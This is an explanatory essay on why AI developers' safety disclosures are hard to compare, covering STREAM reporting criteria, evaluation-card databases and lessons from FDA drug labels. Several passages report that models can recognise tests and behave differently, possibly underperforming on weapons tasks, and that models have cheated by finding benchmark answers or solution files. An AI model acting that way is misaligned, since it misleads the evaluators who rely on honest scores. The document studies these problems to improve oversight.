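# Designing AI safety disclosures that outside researchers can compare across developers

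## What AI developers publish about safety and why it is hard to compare

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and what they do to reduce those dangers. They began doing this voluntarily, but the law in some places now requires part of it. The documents cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and often ordinary faults, such as false answers. Customers, researchers and governments read them to judge how carefully a developer works. Many also want to compare one developer's care with another's, which is much harder because every developer chooses its own tests, wording and layout.

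### Three kinds of document

A safety policy contains a developer's rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and other companies use the term "safety framework". Most of the rules depend on a capability threshold, a level of model ability, named by the developer, at which it must strengthen its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts, or guarding the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run.

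Even short clauses from these policies are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies, includes two in its collection of company commitments, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic promised to notify a US government body "if a model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", where ASL (AI Safety Level) is the company's own scale of protections. Google DeepMind's clause depended on whether a model had reached a "Critical Capability Level", which is a level of ability. Because one trigger was based on protections and the other on abilities, nobody can tell from the two clauses which company would have notified a government first.

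A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. For severe risks, the most important results come from dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a network.

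Developers use different names for similar safety documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google calls its reports model cards, while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta had published 22 "system cards" by 2025, but most of them explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank content. Collecting system cards by title would therefore miss some safety reports and include many documents about content ranking.

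A risk report gives a developer's judgment, with supporting arguments, of how much risk its models pose at a given date. Anthropic publishes one under that name. A risk report can cover several models at once, unlike a system card, which accompanies a model's launch, and its conclusion concerns the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. To check whether a developer kept its commitments, a reader needs the threshold from the policy, the test result from the system card, and the reasoning that connects them from the risk report.

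Different readers want different things from all this. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, have in mind firms that build someone else's model into their own products and have to know its weak points first. For officials and legislators, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a separate card in plain language, which companies would adopt voluntarily and each government body would adapt to its own needs. (The adapting would bring back some of the variety that a common card removes.)

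In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card because online platforms had until then relied on very few, opaque tools to find previously unidentified images. They argue that the published figures allow people who use the classifier to use it as effectively as possible and to improve it.

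### From the model card to the safety policy

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of that article, led the work that these cards descend from. Sidhpurwala and colleagues date the model card to 2018, while Mehraj, who writes on risk in machine-learning systems, dates it to Google in 2019. Both dates are right, because Mitchell and colleagues posted their paper in autumn 2018 and presented it at a conference the following January. They proposed a short document that would let people judge a model on fairness and inclusiveness as well as on the usual performance figures. Google's *Model Cards* page still compares model cards to nutrition information on food and interaction warnings on medicines.

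A system card describes a whole AI system rather than the model alone. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Meta argued for this approach, which it called system-level transparency, because risk arises where data, model and product meet, and a description of the model alone leaves that risk out. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration makes the same distinction. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* cites the agency's definition of system cards as disclosures about entire AI systems, which often contain several models. The distinction matters for comparison because a model that answers a dangerous question in the laboratory may sit behind a filter in the product, so a score for the model and a score for the product measure different things. Developers no longer distinguish carefully between the terms "model card" and "system card", so "system card"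 below covers both.

The cards also grew longer. According to Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had 6 pages of assessment and benchmarks, and its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200, including a psychologist's analysis of the model. Testers value such cards for their hints about how the developers worked.

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft of its own that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as an attempt to build consensus on risks and best practices by working with developers. The companies that signed promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next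 summit, in Paris in February 2025, but they could set those thresholds themselves. The commitments therefore produced more policies but did not give them a common form.

### What "comparable" means

Two disclosures are comparable if they report the same quantity, measured in the same way, over the same scope. For example, one developer might report that its model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, and another might report 95 percent. These figures may measure different quantities if the first developer counted requests that the model declined and the second counted whole conversations in which the user received nothing harmful. The scope may also differ if one developer tested only requests about biology and the other tested requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm.

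The hidden differences in measurement are mostly in the test conditions: the model version, the tools, the prompts, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends before it answers) and the safeguards active during the test. If one developer tried each request once and another tried it ten times with different wordings, a score of 95 percent from the second could well be better than a higher score from the first. Neither score means much without a baseline, such as the score of human experts or of another model. One reporting standard, STREAM, sets out what a developer should state about such tests.

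Even when developers publish comparable figures, a reader who asks which of two developers is "better on safety" is asking one of three questions: whether each has disclosed a given practice, whether that practice is good, or whether the disclosure is true.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to check. A researcher lists the fields, or defined items of information, that a disclosure must contain and looks for each one in the published documents. Organisations that rank companies score each developer on indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded questions, and add up the scores. Anyone can repeat these checks. But a developer that fully describes a poor test scores as well as one that fully describes a good test.

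Judging the quality of a developer's safety tests takes an expert. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Those three led on disclosure, but one of the reviewers who graded them held that their tests still missed "basic risk-assessment standards". Although this is one expert's opinion and is more than a year old, it does show that a company can lead on disclosure and still fall short on quality.

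Readers cannot verify a developer's safety claims from its disclosures alone. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a model card as "a structured disclosure, not a certification", in which the developer records what it is prepared to state. Outside testing is of limited help because the developer often controls what the public sees of the findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes several arrangements. In one, OpenAI published excerpts from testers' reports that both sides had agreed on, but kept the final say over what went into the system card. In another, the company wrote its own summary of the testers' main findings and let them check the facts before release. This check guards against misquotation, but readers still cannot tell whether the company left out an awkward finding.

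### Twenty-two cards and 476,000 words

The fullest recent attempt to compare model and system cards came from Free Systems, a newsletter and research project, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models within about a week in early September 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the evidence behind such releases into something the size of a Pokémon card. They gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling roughly 476,000 words, along with release pages and evaluation reports. Reading the cards alone would take about 33 hours at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute.

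Campsie and colleagues also report an average length of about 30,700 words, but their total of 476,000 words in 22 documents works out to about 21,600 words each. The figures differ because the total covers both model cards and system cards, while the average covers only system cards. At an average of 30,700 words, at most 15 of the 22 documents can be system cards, and the others must be shorter on average. The project's website lists 28 items, but those are models, from nine developers. Anyone who quoted the reported average as the length of a typical document in the collection would overstate it by about 40 percent.

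The cards are harder to compare because of their differences in content than because of their differences in length. Some developers give most of the space to capability benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), others to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of measured results ranges from a handful to dozens. Even developers that publish long tables of scores may have few tests in common.

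Even when two developers report results on the same test, they may have run different versions of it, used only some of its tasks, allowed different tools or set a different reasoning effort. They may also have used different scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps. Any of these differences can change a score, so a gap of a few points may reflect the set-up rather than the model. Gaps are often this small because the best models now score near the maximum on several familiar benchmarks.

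Developers can fairly defend some of this, because they often write a new test when the old ones no longer capture the ability or danger that worries them. If a rule fixed the list of tests, everyone would end up comparing models on questions that all of them can answer. Campsie and colleagues accept this, but add that results from each harder replacement can't be compared with those from earlier releases. A developer could reduce this problem by running the old test alongside the new one for a release or two, though this would take extra time.

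Other claims are almost impossible to measure. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one whose behaviour best fits what its makers intend, but there is no shared scale for comparing that with a rival's claim. Models can also sometimes recognise a behavioural test and act differently in it. Anthropic has reported signs of this in its own testing and warned that it can lower confidence in the results. Many readers rely on intermediaries such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, but his analyses of single cards are often as long as a book, so few people will read two of them to make a comparison.

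### Developers that publish little or nothing

These difficulties arise only when a developer publishes a card. xAI, the developer of Grok, published its first extensive one only with Grok 4.6, in August 2026, and many developers have published less than that. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the study, states that 31 releases had a published safety-test result that the researchers could match to a specific model. Only nine of these had that result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no result for the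 model in question.

The companies may have run tests in private, so the count measures what they published, not how careful they were. It also gives every release the same weight. The nine companies made 857 releases in under six years, about 95 each, so the list must include many minor variants, for which few developers would write a separate report. The finding that only nine results were published at or before launch is harder to discount, because customers were using the other models before any test result was public.

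For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public sources to fill in 45 fields about each of 30 AI agents, without testing the products themselves. Agents are products in which a model uses tools, such as a browser or a company database, to carry out tasks with little human help. The 30 chosen are widely used or come from prominent developers. The researchers found no results of the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. Of the 240 safety fields across all the agents, 135 were empty, compared with 227 of all 1,350 fields. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot each had information in one.

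These numbers are more trustworthy than a plain tally because Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" only when they could confirm that nothing existed. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, although only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

A reader might be tempted to put the two counts together and conclude that the mostly American agents in the index do somewhat better than Chinese models. The counts do not allow it:

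| | SemiAnalysis | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Releases with a published safety-test result | Products with published results of the developer's own safety tests |
| Measure | The result must match a specific model | The result must concern the agent, not the model inside it |
| Scope | Nine Chinese developers, 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 30 prominent agents from several countries, as of 31 December 2025 |
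| No such result found | 826 of 857 (96 percent) | 25 of 30 (83 percent) |

The second figure depends largely on the rule that a result must concern the agent itself. Most of the 30 products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for those models, but a product could still end up with an empty field. Staufer and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that dangerous behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the model. If they are right, a company that buys such an agent cannot rely on the model's system card to judge how safe the product is.

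## Reporting test results so that scores can be compared

Readers can compare scores on dangerous-capability tests only if each developer describes how it ran and scored the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard that lists what developers should report about benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and skill. It does not cover red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find ways past its safeguards, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task. Most of its authors work at the research centre GovAI, at Stanford University, or at METR and SecureBio, which test models themselves. They took comments from 23 outside experts, some at AI companies, and had five people grade two published reports using a late draft of the standard to find unclear wording.

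STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point for a fuller answer. The information must appear in the developer's own report, so citing the paper that introduced the test earns no points. This rule is useful even for well-documented public tests, because developers sometimes change them without explaining how, and a reader who relies on the original paper would not know about the changes.

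### What readers need to know about a test

The developer first has to show how a test is relevant to a threat by naming the capability it measures and the threat that capability could contribute to, such as a small group with little training making a known virus. It also has to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and include one sample question with an answer. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60 percent very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, but a higher score only means the developer should test further. Without this information, a reader who sees a score of 55 percent can't tell whether it is reassuring, or whether the developer chose the cut-off after seeing the result.

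Nine criteria deal with how the test was built and marked, including the number of questions, the form of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, the developer describes their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the marking, the developer names it, describes its instructions and states whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from ability or marking. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models of their own family and marked them more generously. If two developers each use their own model to grade the answers, both scores may therefore be too high, and by different amounts.

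Only three criteria cover the test conditions, which McCaslin and colleagues call "model elicitation", but these conditions probably cause the most confusion. The developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, which prompts, tools and computing limits it used, and how many attempts it allowed. Without these details, a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the testers didn't try hard to get a good answer.

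The way a grader scores refusals can reverse the ranking of two models. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 56.2 percent on a test of molecular biology. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 had refused more than half of the questions but scored above 56.2 percent on the ones it answered. GPT-5.5 ranks higher if refusals count as wrong answers, and Opus 4 ranks higher if the grader ignores them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a sharper contrast on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol planned for launch refused the task, while a version without trained refusals set a new record. Readers who saw only the refusal might conclude that the model could not do the task.

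In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise outside evaluators to also record the reasoning effort, the number of trials and the company that served the model, since two companies can run the same model with materially different results. Under this guidance, the marking should always be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do has to adapt the prompts to each. Two scores obtained with different prompts can therefore be comparable, provided that the developers put similar effort into each prompt and describe that effort.

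Three further criteria require an average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and any results under changed conditions. Without the measure of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether a gap between two scores is real or due to chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 74 to 89 percent, the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

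Developers need to explain what their margins of error measure, though. SecureBio reports a score of 52.0 percent ± 0.3 for GPT-5.5 on its 322-question virology test, from at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the same model answers the same questions again. ISED's method, which allows for a different choice of questions, would give a margin of about 5 points either way. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who compared one developer's ± 0.3 with another's ± 5 would wrongly conclude that the first had tested far more carefully.

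Good practice can make a result look worse by widening its margin of error. The International Network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of a test and report the score only from the remaining questions, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total. On a test of 322 questions, that leaves between 64 and 97 for the score and roughly doubles the margin of error. A developer that tuned its prompts on all the questions would report a smaller margin of error, but its score would be less trustworthy.

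For a human baseline, STREAM requires developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources they had. A developer without human scores has to explain why and offer another comparison. If the human group was small, rushed or poorly motivated, the model will look more impressive than it is. Even a claim that a model beat every expert needs context, because SecureBio often gives its experts only some of the questions. On one test of rare biological knowledge, the only expert to beat GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. Comparing a model only with earlier models can produce what McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect, where each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last even though all of them are already at a worrying level.

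The last five criteria cover interpretation, including any conclusion about whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The developer states its conclusion, the tests that counted most towards it, and the results that would have changed it. It also forecasts how the model's performance might improve after release, says how long staff had to study the results before launch, and reports serious disagreements. If a developer leaves these out, an outsider can't know whether any result would have led to a different decision.

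### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each chemical and biological benchmark separately on every criterion except those for interpretation, which they graded once per report. For each criterion, they then took the best grade earned by any benchmark in any report and called the result "Best Current Practice".

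Their paper gives two totals for the criteria, 28 and 23. The whole standard has 28, but some exclude each other. A test can't both have a human baseline and lack one, and the criteria for human graders are separate from those for automated graders. At most 23 apply to any one test:

| Category | Criteria in the standard | Most that apply to one test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | 6 |
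| Test conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Performance | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretation | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 23 |

Even fewer of the criteria apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report must satisfy "all 28 criteria" to allow independent scrutiny, but they can only mean all the criteria that apply to the test.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included the sample question, a full description of the test conditions, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The total of 16 combines the best grades from different tests in different reports, and no single test came close to it. In the o3 report, one test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly,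 while a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. Opus 4's best result was 11 of 23 and Gemini's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other. For example, all three reports included a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

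The Gemini results were especially hard to interpret because they included no human scores. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how close it was to expert skill. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge in their chart's caption that the experts took a harder form of the virology test than Gemini did, which biases that comparison in Gemini's favor.

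Anthropic's report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but describes it so briefly that readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan and reason. One sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have made that clear.

The grades involve some judgment. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their decisions. To limit the effect of individual judgment, two of them graded most tests independently before all three discussed the results, though only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical developer's reports were probably worse.

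The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so they can't show whether developers follow it. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise on newer models, but no one seems to have published another application of STREAM to system cards.

### The same test with two kinds of answer

The clearest case in the study involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure the practical knowledge needed to fix failed virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that o3 had no more knowledge of virology than o1.

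SecureBio recommends a different form, in which a model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio later tested the two models this way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, a difference of about 29 of the 322 questions.

The second form is harder partly because it leaves less room for luck. With five options, a random guess succeeds one time in five if only one option is right, but one time in 31 if any non-empty combination may be right. In the single-answer form, a model can also find the right answer by eliminating the others, without being sure of each statement. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached its ceiling, the score above which it no longer separates better models from worse ones. They can't be certain, because OpenAI used an early version with slightly different questions, which could explain some of the change.

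The difference between o3's 59 percent and the 52 percent that the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored in April 2026 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse at virology. SecureBio measured the later score itself, with content filters off and reasoning effort at its highest setting, and it was higher than the score of every human expert who had taken the test. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent when SecureBio ran it without Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. Scores on the recommended form have risen from 35 to about 54 percent since o1, although SecureBio may not have used the same settings throughout.

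### When a model recognises the test

STREAM has no criterion for models that recognise a test and act differently in it, but the International Network's guidance does address this. If a model's output during a test mentions that it is being evaluated, the evaluator should report this beside the score and discuss how it might have affected the result. A model that suspects a test may hold back on weapons tasks and score below its real ability, or refuse more requests than it otherwise would and make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

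Remarks in which a model says it is being tested are easier to count than to interpret. An evaluator can find them by reading the transcripts, searching for key phrases, or having another model scan the text, ideally checking a sample of the scanner's findings against human judgment. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the Network notes that researchers can't yet measure this unstated recognition well.

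To compare two developers, a reader would need the share of transcripts in which the model remarks that it is being tested, the method used to find them, and the score with and without them. The method matters most, because a developer that searches only for the word "test" will find fewer cases than one that uses a good scanner, and the more careful developer's model will then seem less trustworthy.

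The guidance treats cheating similarly, because it can also make a score misleading. Models have searched for benchmark answers online and found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators should check the transcripts for cheating, since an average score won't reveal it.

### One record for scores from many reports

Even if every developer filled in every field, readers would still have to collect the scores from dozens of documents. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to do this by machine. Their system draws on a shared repository of test runs, automatically written descriptions of benchmarks, and public catalogues of models. It then matches the different names for the same thing, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" end up in one place. (The project is separate from the similarly named format for short test summaries that Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and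 colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, proposed.)

Most leaderboards list a model, a benchmark and a score. Ghosh and colleagues replace the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels:

1. The family is a group of related tests, such as all those derived from the mathematics benchmark MATH.
2. The composite is a collection that someone publishes under one name, such as the index of the website Artificial Analysis. Some tests belong to none.
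3. The benchmark is a single test with its own questions, such as MATH-500.
4. The split is a part of that test, such as the advanced questions.
5. The metric is the rule for scoring, such as the share of correct answers.

Two scores can be compared only if their paths match. The paper reports two MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, 99.4 percent and 98.9 percent, both from Artificial Analysis. The first has a full path, which ends in the advanced questions, and the second does not, so they may well refer to different parts of the test. Without the path, the difference would look like a mistake.

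The system then attaches four signals to the scores:

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record contains the basic settings for running the test again | The minimum for most tests is two settings, the randomness of the model's output and the maximum length of its answer |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its reporting have an entry | A full record can describe a weak test |
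| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | It relies on what the reporter states about its own ties |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5 percent | It takes no account of chance |

Ghosh and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their abstract reports 101,843 results and the body of the paper reports 101,955, a difference of about 0.1 percent, which is too small to matter for the findings. The abstract also reports 10 interviews with users, but the body reports 12 in most places, and the list of interviewees has 12 entries.

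In the repository, 96.5 percent of results, counted once for each combination of model, benchmark and metric, lack at least one basic setting. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6 percent of the fields for these settings, and the developers had filled in none. Some developers may have published the settings in PDFs that were never added to the repository, so these figures cover only machine-readable records. Even so, a reader who wants to compare thousands of scores faces much the same problem.

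The completeness figure needs more caution. The median benchmark has entries for only 10.7 percent of the fields, mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically written description so far. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description had 93 percent of the fields filled, and the rest had 11 percent.

For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score, so readers have nothing to check it against. Roughly 900 pairs remain, and Ghosh and colleagues give two figures for how often their scores disagree. Scores differ by more than 5 percent in 7.2 percent of the pairs, and in 51.9 percent (94 of 181) of the groups in which several organisations scored the same model with the same metric. The first figure is presumably so much lower because, in most of the pairs, the parties did not report scores that the system could compare.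 The second is the better guide to how often scores disagree when they can be compared directly, but it rests on only 181 groups and does not describe AI scores in general.

Some of those disagreements will be due to chance. A difference of 5 points on a test of 100 questions is well within the interval that ISED calculates. Others are too large to be chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, probably because they used different settings. For Llama 3.2 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9 percent and another 61.8. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the system may have treated two different models as one. Ghosh and colleagues admit that their system can match benchmarks wrongly, and a false match between models would create a false disagreement in the same way.

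A shared record of scores would be least useful for the tests most important to assessing severe risks, because it depends on several parties running the same benchmark. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can report a score on its private questions about biological weapons.

### Hazardous details and poor tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some test questions private. A detailed question about making a weapon, published with its correct answer, could help someone make one, and a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory.

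But most of the fields in STREAM carry no such danger. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the number of questions or the width of a confidence interval, and the human scores that Google DeepMind left out were already in published papers. The danger comes mainly from sample questions and from details of prompts and other methods for getting the most out of a model. Developers can still publish a sample question with the name of the virus and the laboratory steps blacked out, as long as the remaining text shows how hard the question is. For details that developers can't publish, McCaslin and colleagues allow full marks if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees the material and confirms the relevant point in the report.

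*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests further options, including non-disclosure agreements and limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. ISED likewise distinguishes between what the public should see, what trusted bodies such as governments should see, and what only the developer needs. These arrangements protect the details but make comparison harder. If one developer's outside body read every prompt and another's read a summary, their confirmations mean different things even if the wording is identical. Audit cards, a proposed record of who checked a test and with what access, would help readers see the difference.

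ISED also proposes that impartial outside bodies keep a large share of test questions secret and run the tests themselves. This would make scores easier to compare than any reporting form would, because one organisation would put the same questions to every developer's model and mark the answers in the same way. SecureBio already runs its virology test in much the same way.

The other common objection, that a full disclosure can describe a poor test, applies to STREAM too. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. They therefore give no letter grades or pass marks, but concede that they can't fully prevent scores from being misread this way.

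Even good tests have limits that no reporting form can remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and that the worst behaviour found in testing is usually a lower bound on the harm a model could do. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer name a score that would rule a capability out. If the Consensus is right, readers should be slow to accept that any one test rules out a capability, however well the developer has documented it.

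Still, experts can use a detailed report to find a bad test. They can notice that it has too few questions, that the questions have little to do with the threat, or that the developer didn't decide in advance what score would be worrying. The International Network's guidance similarly requires evaluators to explain why a benchmark measures what they say it measures.

But experts may not see the problem until later. OpenAI published the o3 report before SecureBio had published its recommended form of the virology test, so OpenAI had no departure from that recommendation to disclose. Even a report that followed STREAM perfectly in April 2025 would have contained the same two scores of 59 percent. The difference between the models only appeared in a second test, which used a harder form.

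## Standard tables of benefit and harm: evidence from drug labels

Drug companies have had to present test results under prescribed headings for decades, so their labels offer evidence about which parts of a standard form help readers. In the United States, a prescription drug's label, or package insert, is a long document for doctors. The company drafts it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it before the drug goes on sale.

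### Fixed headings and machine-readable labels

By 2000 these labels had become so long and complex that doctors struggled to find what they needed. The FDA ran focus groups, a national survey of doctors and a public meeting. It learned that doctors usually open a label to answer one specific question, and that they wanted a summary at the front. It responded with a new rule, *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006). According to *FDA's New Labeling Rule* (Kaufman and Black, 2006), this was the first major revision of the labelling requirements in 25 years.

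The rule put the sections that doctors use most near the front and added a table of contents and a summary called Highlights. The summary can fill no more than half a page, not counting any boxed warning. If a drug has no known contraindications (situations in which its risks outweigh any benefit), the company must write "none". The company must also show in the table of contents which sections it has left out.

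Most manufacturers opposed Highlights, arguing that such a short summary would omit important warnings and that doctors would read nothing else. The FDA responded by citing research on memory and its own study of non-prescription drug labels, in which a standard format that emphasised the main points helped people choose correctly and read faster. That study supports the layout, but it can't show whether a busy doctor reads past the summary.

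Since 2005 the FDA has published drug labels in Structured Product Labeling, a computer-readable format in which every major section carries a standard code. The agency hoped this would eventually let doctors look up a whole class of drugs with a single query. Outside researchers now process labels on a much larger scale. *Generating Biomedical Knowledge Graphs from Knowledge Bases, Registries, and Multiomic Data* extracted ingredients, uses and boxed warnings from the labels of 152,812 products, downloaded in November 2024. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* used the sections to distinguish reactions in boxed warnings from the same reactions elsewhere in a label.

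But the codes only identify sections, and the text inside them is ordinary prose. For *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions*, people had to mark the side effects by hand. According to *DrugCombo* (2025), the largest repository of such data covers 1,430 medicines and has been out of date since 2015. Language models can now do much of this work. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* (2025) reports results highly consistent with those of experts. Software could extract scores from AI system cards in the same way, but if developers published each score as a coded value, readers would avoid the work and errors of extraction.

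Fixed headings don't guarantee useful content either. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) points out that the label for Abilify, a drug for people whose depression persists on an antidepressant, stated that it reduced depression scores more than a placebo but not by how much. FDA guidance even suggested giving less detail when a new drug works like others of its type. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the approval decision.

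### Rates with and without the drug

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth College, designed the drug facts box to fill this gap. It is a one-page table about one use of one drug. For each good or bad outcome, it gives the percentage of people who had that outcome with the drug and the percentage who had it without. The figures come mainly from the FDA's review documents, which are public but typically hundreds of pages long.

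The box for Abilify shows that, over six weeks, 11 more patients in every 100 had a clinically important improvement on the drug than on a placebo. It also shows that 21 more in every 100 developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still (25 percent on the drug and 4 percent on the placebo). Yet both journal articles about these trials called the drug "well tolerated".

Both columns are necessary, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that three companies each test a drug for preventing heart attacks against a placebo:

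| Heart attacks per 1,000 people | With placebo | With drug | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2 | 1 | 50 percent lower | 1 fewer |
| Drug B | 200 | 100 | 50 percent lower | 100 fewer |
| Drug C | 1 | 1 | None | None |

The makers of A and B can both truthfully advertise a risk that is "50 percent lower", but doctors would have to treat 1,000 people with A to prevent one heart attack, and only 10 with B. C does nothing, but its maker tested it on healthier people, so a reader who saw only the rates for people taking the drugs would rank it level with A and far ahead of B.

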